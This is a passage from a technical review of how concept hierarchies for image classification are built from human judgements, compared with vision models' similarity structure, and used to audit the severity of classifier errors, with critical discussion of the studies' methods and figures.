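If one worker wrongly links a car from one group to a car from another, the two groups become a single class, so Gebru and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers. If car 1 matches car 2 and car 2 matches car 3, then car 1 should match car 3, and the team repeated the questions where it didn't. This rule may fail when differences are small, because a car can change a little every year until the first and last versions look clearly different.

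To test the classes, the team hired an expert to group all 92 types of Honda Accord sedan. For each type, they counted the other types that both the expert and the workers had grouped with it, and divided by the number that at least one of them had. If the workers grouped a type with A, B and C and the expert grouped it with B, C and D, the score would be 2/4, or 50%. The average was 81%. There was only one expert, so this can't be compared with how closely two experts would agree. Most of the workers' errors were differences they had missed, so the classes are probably somewhat too broad.

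The team then collected 712,430 photographs from sales advertisements to train a classifier, taking the make, model, year and trim from the advertisements' titles. Of 17,000 photographs checked, 96.6% had the right class. A classifier trained on the 2,657 classes chose the right one 67.6% of the time. The team did not train another classifier on the original list, so this figure doesn't show how much the merging helped. There is still a strong case for merging, because a classifier can't learn a distinction that the photographs don't show, and training on such a distinction penalises it for wrong guesses it can't avoid.

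The same question could have revealed that ImageNet's "laptop" and "notebook" classes overlap. It would be less useful for building a hierarchy, because the answers don't show how similar two different-looking cars are. The upper levels of the car hierarchy still came from the manufacturers.

### One person shaping one classifier

Researchers who use groups of workers have to combine answers from people who may mean different things. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building a separate classifier for each person. The system is for subjective concepts such as "healthy food", which people often haven't fully worked out when they start. The team based it on interviews with five professional content moderators and on 20 definitions that moderators had written.

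In the first stage, scoping, the system breaks the concept into at most three simpler parts. "People exercising", for example, becomes "people" and "exercise". A language model then proposes sub-concepts that might belong and others that might not, with images of each. For healthy food, these included smoothies and fresh juices, raw ingredients, and people cooking or shopping. The user decides whether each one counts, doesn't count, or isn't worth mentioning. The result is a small hierarchy in words, with sub-concepts under the main concept.

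The second stage looks for borderline images. A common approach is to pick images that the classifier rates close to 50%, but a vision-language model can be confident about a picture that people find ambiguous. The system therefore searches by meaning, in these steps:

1. A language model writes search queries for doubtful cases, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressing, and the system retrieves about 50 to 100 images for each.
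2. The system removes near-duplicates and sorts the images into groups that look alike.
3. It picks the group with the highest value of

   average usefulness so far + β · √(log t / n)

   where t is the number of the current round and n is how often the user has already seen that group. Usefulness means, for example, how many of the classifier's errors the group helped to correct. The second term favours groups that the user has seldom seen, and β controls how strongly.
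4. A model describes some of the group's images in a sentence each, and the system selects images with similar descriptions, so that each batch raises one issue, such as how much creamy sauce is acceptable.

The user labels the images and can explain any disagreement with the classifier. A language model then drafts several new versions of the definition, and the system keeps the one that best matches all of the user's labels so far. The classifier is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with this definition as its instructions. The user's answers change these instructions but do not fine-tune the model, so its representations stay the same.

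### What nine users achieved

Nine people without professional moderation experience each took part in two 90-minute sessions. One session was about healthy food and the other was about "paid to play", which covers images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each person used Agile Deliberation for one concept and worked manually on the other, in random order. In the manual sessions, people searched for images and edited the definition themselves, and could refer to an automatically written one. After about 45 minutes of work on a definition, each person labelled 200 new images to test the classifier.

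The team also tested two automatic baselines on each person's labels. One gave Gemini only the initial description of the concept. The other, Modeling Collaborator, used a language model to expand the description without asking the user anything.

The scores are F1, which combines precision, the share of images the classifier accepts that the user would accept too, with recall, the share of images the user would accept that the classifier finds:

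F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Concept and method | Initial description | Automatic expansion | After the session | Change from initial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | +0.11 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 | +0.08 |
| Healthy food, Agile | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.10 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.03 |

Agile Deliberation beat the initial description by about 10 points on average and the automatic expansion by about 7. These comparisons are fairly informative because they use the same people's labels. They suggest that asking people what they mean works better than having a language model guess.

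The comparison with manual work is much weaker. For "healthy food", the initial description scored 0.48 in the Agile group and 0.82 in the manual group, with the same model and concept. People in the Agile group apparently had much stricter ideas of healthy food, so their classifier had more room to improve. For "paid to play", where the starting scores were closer, Agile Deliberation gained only three points more than manual work. The groups were also small. If the team divided participants evenly, each of the four groups had only four or five people.

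That advantage looked even less certain when Wang and colleagues gave the finished definitions to two other vision-language models. For "paid to play", the manual definitions now brought the larger gains, 15 and 12 points compared with 6 and 10 for the Agile ones. For "healthy food", the Agile definitions brought gains of 5 points on both models, while the manual ones brought no gain on one and a loss of 5 points on the other.

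The improvements came from stricter classifiers. In the Agile sessions on healthy food, precision rose from 0.33 to 0.44 while recall fell from 0.99 to 0.84. That trade-off may suit someone choosing pictures for a food website, but a moderator looking for harmful images might prefer to catch more of them, even with more false alarms.

All nine participants preferred the system to manual work and reported less effort and stress. But they found it about equally easy to create a comprehensive definition with the system or manually. The study didn't test the parts of the system separately, so it is unclear whether the gains came from the hierarchy of sub-concepts, the borderline images or the automatic rewriting.

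### Twenty people and one hundred images

Agile Deliberation gives people sub-concepts to accept or reject, whereas Eschner, Kramml and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis*, let people invent their own. They gave 20 university students and staff 100 computer-generated images of people at work, each showing a different occupation. Participants had to describe how the images resembled or differed from each other apart from the occupations. They could move the images around on a large touch table, write concepts on a laptop, and draw lines between related concepts.

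Two researchers merged equivalent labels, such as "men" and "male", which left 343 concepts. About 60% of these were each noted by only one participant, and no concept appeared in everyone's notes. The most common were "male", from 15 people, and "female", from 14. Only a few people mentioned concepts such as coffee, open hands and illness.

The 60% is weaker evidence of disagreement than it first appears, because it measures what people thought worth mentioning. Someone who didn't write "coffee" would probably still agree that a picture showed coffee. A path question measures whether people accept a proposed relation. The instructions also excluded occupation, the most obvious way to group these images. Agreement would probably be higher for a collection of dogs, cars and chairs.

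The way people organized their notes is more of a problem for hierarchies. Most participants made several small, separate groups, each with a heading such as "background" or "facial expression" and a few concepts around it. A picture of a smiling woman outdoors belongs in several of these groups, just as a bagel belongs in several food categories. Only 4 of the 20 sets of notes were connected and deep enough to resemble a strict hierarchy.

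Two people can organise the same image collection thoroughly and have little vocabulary in common. To check the participants' concepts, Eschner and colleagues asked 146 online workers which of the 343 concepts appeared in which images. For 19 of the 20 participants, every image matched at least one of their concepts. On average, 98% of the images had a unique combination of concepts.

This supports Wang and colleagues' choice to build one classifier per person. It also suggests that a shared hierarchy should come from questions that everyone answers, because many concepts in free descriptions would come from only one person.

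Eschner and colleagues also tested whether CLIP, an older vision-language model that scores how well a text fits an image, could assign the images to people's concepts. For the typical participant, its scores were at least moderately accurate for only about 20% of the concepts. The team chose CLIP for its speed and noted that newer models describe images much better, so this result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

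### Agreement, cost and the finished classifier

The projects asked different questions of different people, so their headline scores are not comparable. This table shows what each design can measure.

| Project | Agreement | Cost | Finished classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilton and colleagues | Overlap with four experts' categories | $35 to $224 per collection, about one to three times an expert's fee | None |
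| Bragg and colleagues | Accuracy of workers' combined votes on each item | About a tenth of CASCADE's votes per item | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Match with WordNet, and doubt about each link | 4 cents for five answers | None |
| Gebru and colleagues | Match with one expert on one car model | $6,000, compared with an estimated $119,000 for experts | Yes, but no comparison with the original labels |
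| Wang and colleagues | Match between each person and their own classifier | A 90-minute session per person and concept | Yes, with three comparisons |
| Eschner and colleagues | Overlap between people's freely chosen concepts | About 77 minutes and €20 per person, plus online workers | None, only a test of an existing model |

Asking many people short questions is the cheapest way to get answers, but someone first has to supply the categories. Language models can now do much of this. In *Interactive Taxonomy Development with Hybrid Methods*, Qu, Gopinathan and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a system that finds new topics in a collection of texts and suggests where they belong in a hierarchy, while a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. They have not yet tested whether it saves time or improves the result. Eschner and colleagues warn that such suggestions could lead people to settle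 for popular concepts. The 60% of concepts that only one person thought of would be most at risk.

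## Comparisons of trained models with people's similarity judgements

In a trained classifier, the distance between two images' representations measures how similar the images are to the model. Researchers can check this measure by using it to answer similarity questions and comparing the results with people's answers to the same questions. Most of the studies below make this comparison directly, without building a hierarchy first. Only the oldest, from 2018, also drew trees from people's answers.

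### Where the answers come from

The biggest collection of similarity judgements is THINGS, which uses photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. Martin Hebart and colleagues showed online workers three randomly chosen objects at a time and asked them to pick the odd one out. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people in the first round. The public collection has since grown to 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, according to *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024).

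The 1,854 objects in THINGS form more than a billion possible triplets, and the dataset covers less than half a percent of them. A pair such as a violin and a cello appears in about eight triplets on average, usually with an unrelated third object. This is plenty to show broadly what people find alike, but it provides little evidence about the lower branches of a category tree.

Brett Roads and Bradley Love collected ImageNet-HSJ (for "human similarity judgements") using photographs from ImageNet. According to Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, each person saw nine photographs in a grid and picked the two most like the one in the centre. Born and colleagues turn each response into six triplets by setting the two chosen photographs against each of the six rejected ones. They acknowledge that this assumes the chosen two resemble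 each other, which they may not. For example, someone who sees a horse and cart in the centre could reasonably pick a cow and a bicycle.

Levels is the only one of the three designed around category levels. For this dataset, Muttenthaler and colleagues recruited 508 people online and kept 473, after dropping those who failed easy check questions, often ran out of time or did not finish. Each person judged 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs, and five people judged each triplet. Broad triplets show three different categories, such as a teapot, a lizard and a bus. Boundary triplets show two photographs from one class and one from another, such as two beagles and a teapot. Within-class triplets show three photographs from one class, such as three beagles.

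The team merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 717 WordNet categories and sampled evenly from those, so that the many dog breeds wouldn't dominate. They therefore used WordNet, rather than participants' judgements, to define which triplets counted as broad. The instructions told people they could judge by meaning or appearance, so the answers probably mix the two.

### How a model picks the odd one out

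Most models in these studies never receive the question. The researchers feed in the three photographs one at a time, record the representation of each, and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair:

s(i, j) = (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (|xᵢ| · |xⱼ|)

The cosine similarity of two photographs is found by multiplying the model's two lists of numbers entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the lists' lengths as vectors, so that only their direction counts. Of three photographs, the one left out of the most similar pair is the model's odd one out. Guessing would match people's choice a third of the time.

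In a made-up example, a model represents each image with two numbers, the first high for fur and the second high for sandy backgrounds. A cat is (3, 1), a fox in the desert is (1, 3) and a starfish on a beach is (0, 3). The cosine similarity is 0.95 for fox and starfish, 0.60 for cat and fox, and 0.32 for cat and starfish, so the model picks the cat as the odd one out. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.

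Researchers can also turn the similarities into probabilities by dividing exp(s) for each pair by the sum of exp(s) over all three pairs. In the example, the fox and the starfish have only a 45% probability of staying together. Researchers can then compare a model's uncertainty with people's hesitation.

### How good a score can be

People often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out, so no model can match every answer. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' examples, the choice is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling for THINGS by collecting 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. Always predicting the most common answer to each triplet would match 67.22% of individual answers, so a model that scores 60% on THINGS is doing well.

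For Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how often one person's answer to a triplet matched the majority of the other four, repeating this for all five people. The answers matched 61.92% of the time on broad triplets, 65.92% on within-class triplets and 89.21% on boundary triplets. The paper calls these figures noise ceilings, but it scores models against the majority of all five people, which is easier to predict than one person's answer.

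A model can match the majority choice much more often than one person does. If, on every triplet, 60% of people would pick one photograph, 25% another and 15% the third, one person would match the majority of four others about 50% of the time, with ties broken at random. A program that always named the most popular photograph would match the majority of five about 76% of the time. The Levels figures measure how much people agree, so a model that only just reaches them still has room to improve.

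### The missing taxonomy of 2018

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, asked people to rate similarity instead of picking the odd one out. They gathered six sets of 120 photographs, and more than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within a set from 0 to 10, with ten ratings for every pair. They compared the average ratings with several networks, and VGG, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, matched them best.

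For the animals, they also built one tree from people's ratings and another from the network's similarities. Only the tree from people's ratings had an intuitive taxonomic structure. The network's groupings of a second set of animal photographs suggest what was missing, since they put primates with four-legged animals and small land animals with sea creatures.

Peterson and colleagues then gave each number in the representation its own weight:

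s(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · fᵢₖ · fⱼₖ

Here fᵢₖ is the kth number for photograph i, and the weights wₖ are fitted to people's ratings, with a penalty on large weights. In the invented example, the unweighted sums are 9 for the fox and starfish and 6 for the cat and fox. If fur gets a weight of 2 and sand a weight of 0.5, the sum for the fox and starfish falls to 4.5 and the sum for the cat and fox rises to 7.5, making the cat and fox the more similar pair.

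Reweighting restored almost all of the taxonomic structure in the animal tree. The network had evidently learned the features that people use to group animals, but weighted them wrongly. This table shows how much of the variation in people's ratings VGG explained.

| Photographs | Before | Reweighted, new pairs | Reweighted, new photographs | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
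| Animals | 58% | 84% | 74% | 90% |
| Automobiles | 51% | 79% | 58% | 83% |
| Various | 37% | 72% | 54% | 70% |
| Fruits | 27% | 53% | 36% | 57% |
| Vegetables | 27% | 52% | 35% | 62% |
| Furniture | 19% | 67% | 35% | 65% |

The middle columns differ in how strict the test is. For "new pairs", the weights had been fitted to other pairs with the same photographs, but not to the pair being tested. When the photographs were also new, much of the gain disappeared, especially for furniture. The weights also carried over badly from one set to another. Those fitted to animals explained only 2% of the variation for furniture, which is less than was explained without weights.

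Peterson and colleagues improved their average result from 30% to 60% by fitting one set of weights to all six sets at once. They also report that weights fitted to five sets predict the sixth well. But for fruits, weights fitted to the other five sets reach 63%, higher than the 53% from weights fitted to fruits themselves, which is hard to explain.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the weights captured something about people. In it, 2,880 participants had to learn categories of new photographs by trial and error, and were told "correct" or "incorrect" after each guess. They learned categories based on VGG's features more easily when the similarities had been reweighted.

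### Training matters more than size

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested a wide range of models on THINGS in 2022 and found almost no connection between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and how closely it matched people's similarity judgements. The correlation was 0.099, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The design and size of the network hardly affected how well it matched people's judgements. Networks with different designs but the same loss got similar scores, even when some were much better classifiers than others. Changing the loss while keeping the design the same led to quite different scores. Models trained on pictures with text, or on label collections larger and more varied than ImageNet, generally matched people better.

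The researchers in the same study made a second triplet test from CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses, and better ImageNet classifiers did score higher on it. A model can therefore get better at recovering CIFAR-100's groups without getting better at predicting what people say, so a ready-made label hierarchy may not be a good substitute for people's answers.

The team also fitted a linear transformation to each model, which can mix the numbers in a representation as well as reweight them. This raised scores a lot, but all the models trained on image-text pairs or on the largest label collection scored between 60% and 61.5%, even though the image-text training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The researchers concluded that more data alone was unlikely to close the remaining gap to 67.22%. The models captured some of people's concepts, such as animals and food, much better than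 others, such as sports equipment and objects associated with royalty.

### When fitting hides the differences

For a representation of 768 numbers, a transformation of this kind has 768 × 768 = 589,824 adjustable values, compared with 768 for simple reweighting. If two very different models both reach 61% after fitting, both may organise objects as people do, or the fitting may have corrected each model's flaws.

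Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the procedure can tell models apart, using answers from a model instead of people. They fitted 20 models to THINGS, then picked one and used it to generate artificial answers with about as much random disagreement as people show. They fitted all 20 models to these answers from scratch and checked which predicted new answers best. If the procedure works, it should be the model that produced the answers.

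The model that had produced the answers won less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, which is still a large experiment, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The errors favoured a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which repeatedly won on answers that other models had produced. Giving every model the same number of adjustable values did not help.

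Comparisons with real human answers are harder still, because none of the candidate models is the human mind that produced them. Less fitting would help, though the models then predict people's answers much less well. These lower scores are more useful for judging whether ordinary training produces human-like similarities, because only a score without fitting shows how the model's own distances arrange things. A score after fitting shows that the necessary information is somewhere in the representation.

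### Unadapted models on Levels

The scores below are for models without any such fitting. ViT is a common network design, and S, B and L stand for small, base and large. DINOv1 and DINOv2 are self-supervised, meaning they learned from images without labels, partly by matching altered versions of the same photograph. SigLIP learned to match pictures with text, and CapPa learned to write captions.

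| Model | Training | Broad | Within class | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 40.08% | 51.30% | 92.23% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.10% | 46.04% | 88.73% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 35.45% | 40.75% | 93.67% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | ImageNet without labels | 52.44% | 62.92% | 90.09% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | More images without labels | 57.38% | 57.72% | 89.74% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | Images with text | 46.88% | 53.44% | 81.96% |
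| CapPa ViT-B | Images with captions | 42.99% | 49.36% | 70.37% |
| One person against the others | | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |

On boundary triplets, most models agree with the majority about as often as a person agrees with the others. On broad triplets, such as a teapot, a lizard and a bus, the two larger label-trained models, including ViT-L, match people's choice of the odd one out barely more often than they would by guessing.

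Much of this pattern arises because the standard loss treats all wrong labels alike. To lower the loss, training has to bring photographs with the same label together and separate them from all the others, which is what boundary triplets test. The loss does not reward a model for placing lizards nearer to dogs than to plants. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

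The loss does not reward a model for preserving the differences people notice within a class, and somewhat favours removing them, since every beagle must get the same label. ViT-L has the highest boundary score in the table and the lowest scores on the other two kinds of triplet. This would be expected if a bigger network learns the labelling task more thoroughly.

The most direct evidence comes from ViT-B and DINOv1, which have the same design and learned from the same dataset. DINOv1, trained without labels, scored 16 points higher than ViT-B on broad triplets, 17 points higher within classes and slightly higher at boundaries. So the images contain much of the structure that people use, and training on labels seems to lose some of it. The training methods differ in other ways too, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. The choice of layer may also matter. The Levels scores for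 label-trained models come from the layer just before the final one, but Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that with the standard loss, the final layer, which holds a score for each class, matches people's judgements better.

Training on different labels might help models with broad categories. Ecoset, a dataset of 565 classes, was intended to produce more human-like models. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that models trained on it did worse than ImageNet models in most settings, but their figures are more mixed. Three of the four network designs scored higher on broad triplets when trained on Ecoset than on ImageNet. Inception v3, for example, scored 45.86% with Ecoset and 36.08% with ImageNet. Scores fell most at class boundaries, where ResNet-50 scored 63.85% with Ecoset and 91.90% with ImageNet. ImageNet models had an advantage there because the boundaries were between ImageNet's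 own classes.

The evidence is less clear on which kind of training suits which level. *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024), an early report on Levels, found that image-text models matched people best on broad triplets and self-supervised models on within-class ones. It tested only two models of each type. In the later, fuller results, the self-supervised DINOv2 scores best among unadapted models on broad triplets too.

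The models' uncertainty also matched people's poorly. People were generally slower on triplets they disagreed about. They typically took 2.04 seconds on boundary triplets, 3.07 on within-class ones and 3.25 on broad ones. For unadapted models, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's response times was between 0.21 and 0.43 on boundary triplets and at most 0.18 on broad ones.

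### Asking a model in words

Researchers can put the question directly to models that accept both images and text. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed three photographs in sequence to two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked which photograph was least similar to the other two.

| Triplets | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 55.0% | 61.3% |
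| Within class | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Boundary | 89.2% | 89.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority on broad triplets nearly as often as one person agrees with the others, and it outperformed every unadapted vision model. The paper still calls both models weak on broad triplets because vision models fine-tuned on human-like judgements scored higher. Google has released newer generations of Gemini since 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

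The two methods also measure different things. A model's spoken or written answer can draw on everything it has learned from text, including that lizards and dogs are both animals, so it does not show whether the part of the model that processes images places photographs of lizards and dogs close together. That may not matter to a developer who only wants sensible answers, but it matters to one who plans to use the image representations in another program, such as a photo search.

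### One set of distances may not be enough

All the scores from representations assume that a model has one fixed similarity for each pair of images. Peterson and colleagues' weights worked for animals but failed for furniture, which suggested that people use different features for different categories. Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, studied this by pruning, which removes some features from a representation and leaves the rest unchanged. For each category, they kept the features that best predicted people's similarity judgements, and they found that animals, fruits, vegetables, furniture and means of transport each needed a different set.

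Networks often store the same information more than once, so Bavaresco and colleagues also checked whether the selections expressed the same information in different ways, and found that they did not. Even within a category, the features that predicted judgements about very similar objects differed from those that predicted judgements about less similar ones. This is a problem for methods that build a whole tree from one table of similarities, because the features that separate two kinds of apple may be wrong for separating fruit from furniture.

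People's judgements also shift with the other items in view, as Amos Tversky found with countries in the 1970s. Born and colleagues built this into a model in 2026 by letting a context image change how the numbers in a representation combine:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A(c) xⱼ

A(c) is a table of weights that a small network calculates from the context image c. In one example, the three photographs show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model without context left out the dog, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. With a deer as context, both people and the model that uses context left out the canoe.

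| Model, before human-based fine-tuning | Unadapted | Fitted without context | Fitted with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |

Context added 7 to 10 points for these models, and about 9 for versions fine-tuned to match people. Part of that gain may come from how the triplets were made. In ImageNet-HSJ, their source, people chose two photographs for their likeness to a central one, which serves as the context. A program could do well by dropping whichever photograph looks least like the central one. The comparison does not include such a program, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain reflects a human-like shift of attention.

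Still, the horse and cart, like the bagel, has no single right place in a tree with one parent per category. People may group it with the animals or with the vehicles, depending on what else they are looking at.

### What 162 models have in common

If models trained in different ways arrive at the same categories, those categories probably come from the images and not just from the labels. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for shared categories in 162 vision models. For each model, they calculated the similarities between 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more. One dimension might be high for animals and another for anything red. They then matched the dimensions of every pair of models and measured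 how consistently each one reappeared.

Most models had some widely shared dimensions and some that were nearly unique to them. Online raters looked at the photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions and said what the photographs had in common. They could make no sense of 78% of the least shared dimensions, but only 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% had to do with the kind of object, alone or together with its appearance. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the other half (42% against 37%).

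This gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds will learn much the same concepts from the same world. But the agreement is partial. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model typically score 0.84. The unshared dimensions also contributed just as much to a model's similarities as the shared ones, which may be one reason unadapted models do so badly on broad triplets. People built most of the 162 models for tasks they care about, so the models are not a random sample of possible minds.

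Mahner and colleagues found no single cause of the sharing in network design, loss, training data or size. Some of their comparisons were too small to be conclusive. For instance, they found a large difference between two types of self-supervised training, but with only ten models in all, they could not rule out chance. Their method also cannot recover features that combine several levels of abstraction, so it can find "animal" and "dog" as separate dimensions but does not show that "dog" belongs under "animal".

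Some human categories may be impossible to learn from images alone. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, a commentary on experiments with monkeys, reports that the animals could apply many rules to new pictures, such as living versus non-living things, but failed with rules that depend on human culture. In this respect, they were closer to networks trained only on images than to people. It makes sense that neither would discover which objects people count as toys or sports equipment. More photographs are unlikely to teach a model such categories, but text or people's answers could.

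### Similarity without a hierarchy

A high similarity does not show how two categories are related. ImageNet's "laptop" and "notebook" are similar because they are nearly the same thing, "African elephant" and "tusker" because one category contains the other, and two breeds of terrier because both are kinds of terrier. A model could match people's judgements on all three pairs and still carry no information about which category contains which. Path questions are better suited to testing this, because "Is an African elephant a type of tusker?" and the reverse question can have different answers.

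A model can also agree with people on triplets while using a different rule. Wang gives the example of a learner that sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be bird against fish, pink against grey, or flying against swimming. Only a new case, such as a penguin, which is a bird but swims, can distinguish the first rule from the last. Randomly chosen triplets contain few such cases, so a model can score well with the wrong rule. Choosing triplets on which the candidate models disagree would make the test harder, and Avitan and Golan recommend this for telling models apart.

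A good score also doesn't mean that the model's categories are nested. ViT-L scores very well at class boundaries, but its neatly separated classes are arranged almost randomly when compared with people's judgements. A model that scores well on broad triplets might have its categories spread out like places on a map, with no branches. A clustering program would produce a tree from either arrangement, so researchers would have to test the model's similarities as they would test people's, for example against the ultrametric condition.

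Finally, similarity in the representation does not determine which mistakes a classifier makes. Its last step turns the representation into a score for each class, and training adjusts that step to get the labels right. A model could place beagles sensibly among the other dogs and still give a blurred photograph of a beagle an absurd label.

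## Audits that test a model's errors against a hierarchy

A classifier that labels a beagle "basset hound" has made a smaller mistake than one that labels it "teapot". Auditors can use a concept hierarchy to measure the difference. Nearly all the audits below test an already trained model against an existing hierarchy, such as WordNet or CIFAR-100's superclasses, without asking people how the categories fit together.

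### Distance to the lowest shared ancestor

The usual measure of a mistake's severity is the height of the lowest ancestor shared by the correct and predicted classes. For example, a small tree might have poodle and golden retriever at height 0, dog at 1, animal at 2 and "thing" at 3. A model that calls a poodle a golden retriever makes a mistake of severity 1, because both are dogs. If it calls the poodle a truck, the severity is 3, because their only shared ancestor is "thing".

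Bertinetto and colleagues advise reading this scale as logarithmic because the number of classes under an ancestor grows exponentially with its height. If every branch splits in two, an ancestor at height 3 covers 8 classes and one at height 10 covers 1,024.

The researchers who built ImageNet proposed this measure, but the organisers of the annual competition dropped it after 2011 because it ranked the entries in the same order as the plain error rate. If correct answers count as zero, the average over all images equals the error rate multiplied by the average severity of the mistakes, so the two rankings are likely to match when severity is nearly constant. In one of Bertinetto and colleagues' tests, a standard classifier got 31.6% of images wrong, with an average severity of 6.97 in a tree of height 13, which gives an overall score of 2.20. They also found that well-known networks had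 made far fewer mistakes over the years, while the severity of the remaining mistakes had hardly changed.

Averaging severity over the mistakes alone creates a different problem, because a less accurate model can score better. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) compares a hypothetical model whose only mistake is to call a maple a rocket with one that gets every image wrong but always picks something close, such as oak for maple. The second model has the better severity score. *Hier-COS* (2025) adds that these averages depend on the height and branching of the tree, which makes them hard to compare across datasets.

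Some researchers use a score between 0 and 1 instead. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, grade 18 models' names for photographed organisms with

similarity = 2 · depth(shared ancestor) / (depth(answer) + depth(correct name))

where depth counts steps down from the top. In the small tree, golden retriever for poodle scores 2 · 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67, and truck for poodle scores 0. Rayeed and colleagues also report a score that accepts synonyms, so a cougar can be *Felis concolor* or *Puma concolor*.

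All such scores have trouble with answers at the wrong level of the hierarchy. Mueller reports that these answers are a major source of error in image classifiers, and that systems trained on hierarchies often labelled a noisy picture of a hammer "product" or "metal". *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) describes a score that rewards depth so strictly that answering "dog" gets less than full marks even when the correct label is "dog".

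Height in a tree also ignores the direction of a mistake. *H²EDL* (2026) contrasts the clinical consequences of confusing two types of mole with those of calling a melanoma benign. A suitable tree can score those two mistakes differently, but it gives the same score to calling a melanoma a mole and calling a mole a melanoma. The first can be fatal, while the second may lead only to an unnecessary biopsy.

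### What severity says about future performance

A model's mistakes can show which features it relies on. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, give the example of an ostrich. A model that relies on long necks and long legs might mislabel it as a flamingo, while one that relies on grass might label it a lion. The second model is more likely to fail when the ostrich appears somewhere without grass.

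Shi and colleagues tested 75 models and found that those with milder mistakes on ImageNet also tended to be more accurate on five collections of less ordinary images, such as sketches. This is a good reason to measure the severity of mistakes, but weaker evidence for using people's categories to do it. The measure also worked with hierarchies built by a clustering program, so a tree that groups similar classes together seems to be enough.

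### Adding probabilities up the hierarchy

Measures of severity usually use only a model's top answer. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities of all the classes. For each image, it gives every class in the hierarchy the model's probability for that class, and each broader concept the sum of the values below it. In CIFAR-100, for example, the value of "flowers" is the total for orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips.

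Their first measure, abstraction match, is the amount of uncertainty that disappears when one moves up a level. It uses entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one concept and largest when it is spread evenly:

H = −Σ v · log v

match = average over images of [H(narrower level) − H(broader level)]

Here v is the value of each concept at a level. Boggust and colleagues show three images for which the model split its probability roughly 60/20/20 among three classes. The table gives the entropies for an exact split, on the assumption that shark has the 60% in the second row.

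| Classes | Superclass probabilities | Entropy of classes | Entropy of superclasses | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 100% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | 60%, 40% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Three classes from unrelated superclasses | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

In the first case, the model's candidates are all trees and differ only in species. In the last, they include a large animal and a member of the fruit and vegetable group. Boggust and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate elephants with mushrooms because both are grey. They might want to penalise such confusion even when the top answer is correct.

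But the formula does not use the correct label, so a model that divides its probability between three kinds of tree gets the full 0.95 even if the photograph shows a bus. An audit therefore needs both abstraction match, which measures whether a model's candidates belong together, and severity, which measures how far its answer is from the truth.

Concept co-confusion, the second measure, looks for pairs of concepts between which a model often hesitates:

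C(a, b) = Σ H(vₐ, v_b) / Σ H(0.5, 0.5)

Both sums run over all the images. An image with values of 0.6 and 0.4 contributes 0.97 to the average, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 0.47. High scores are expected for a concept and its parent, so the pairs worth examining are those that the hierarchy separates. The formula as printed is flawed because values of 0.4 and 0 give 0.53, even though the model put no probability on the second concept. An auditor should therefore check the images behind a high score before concluding that the model confuses the two concepts.

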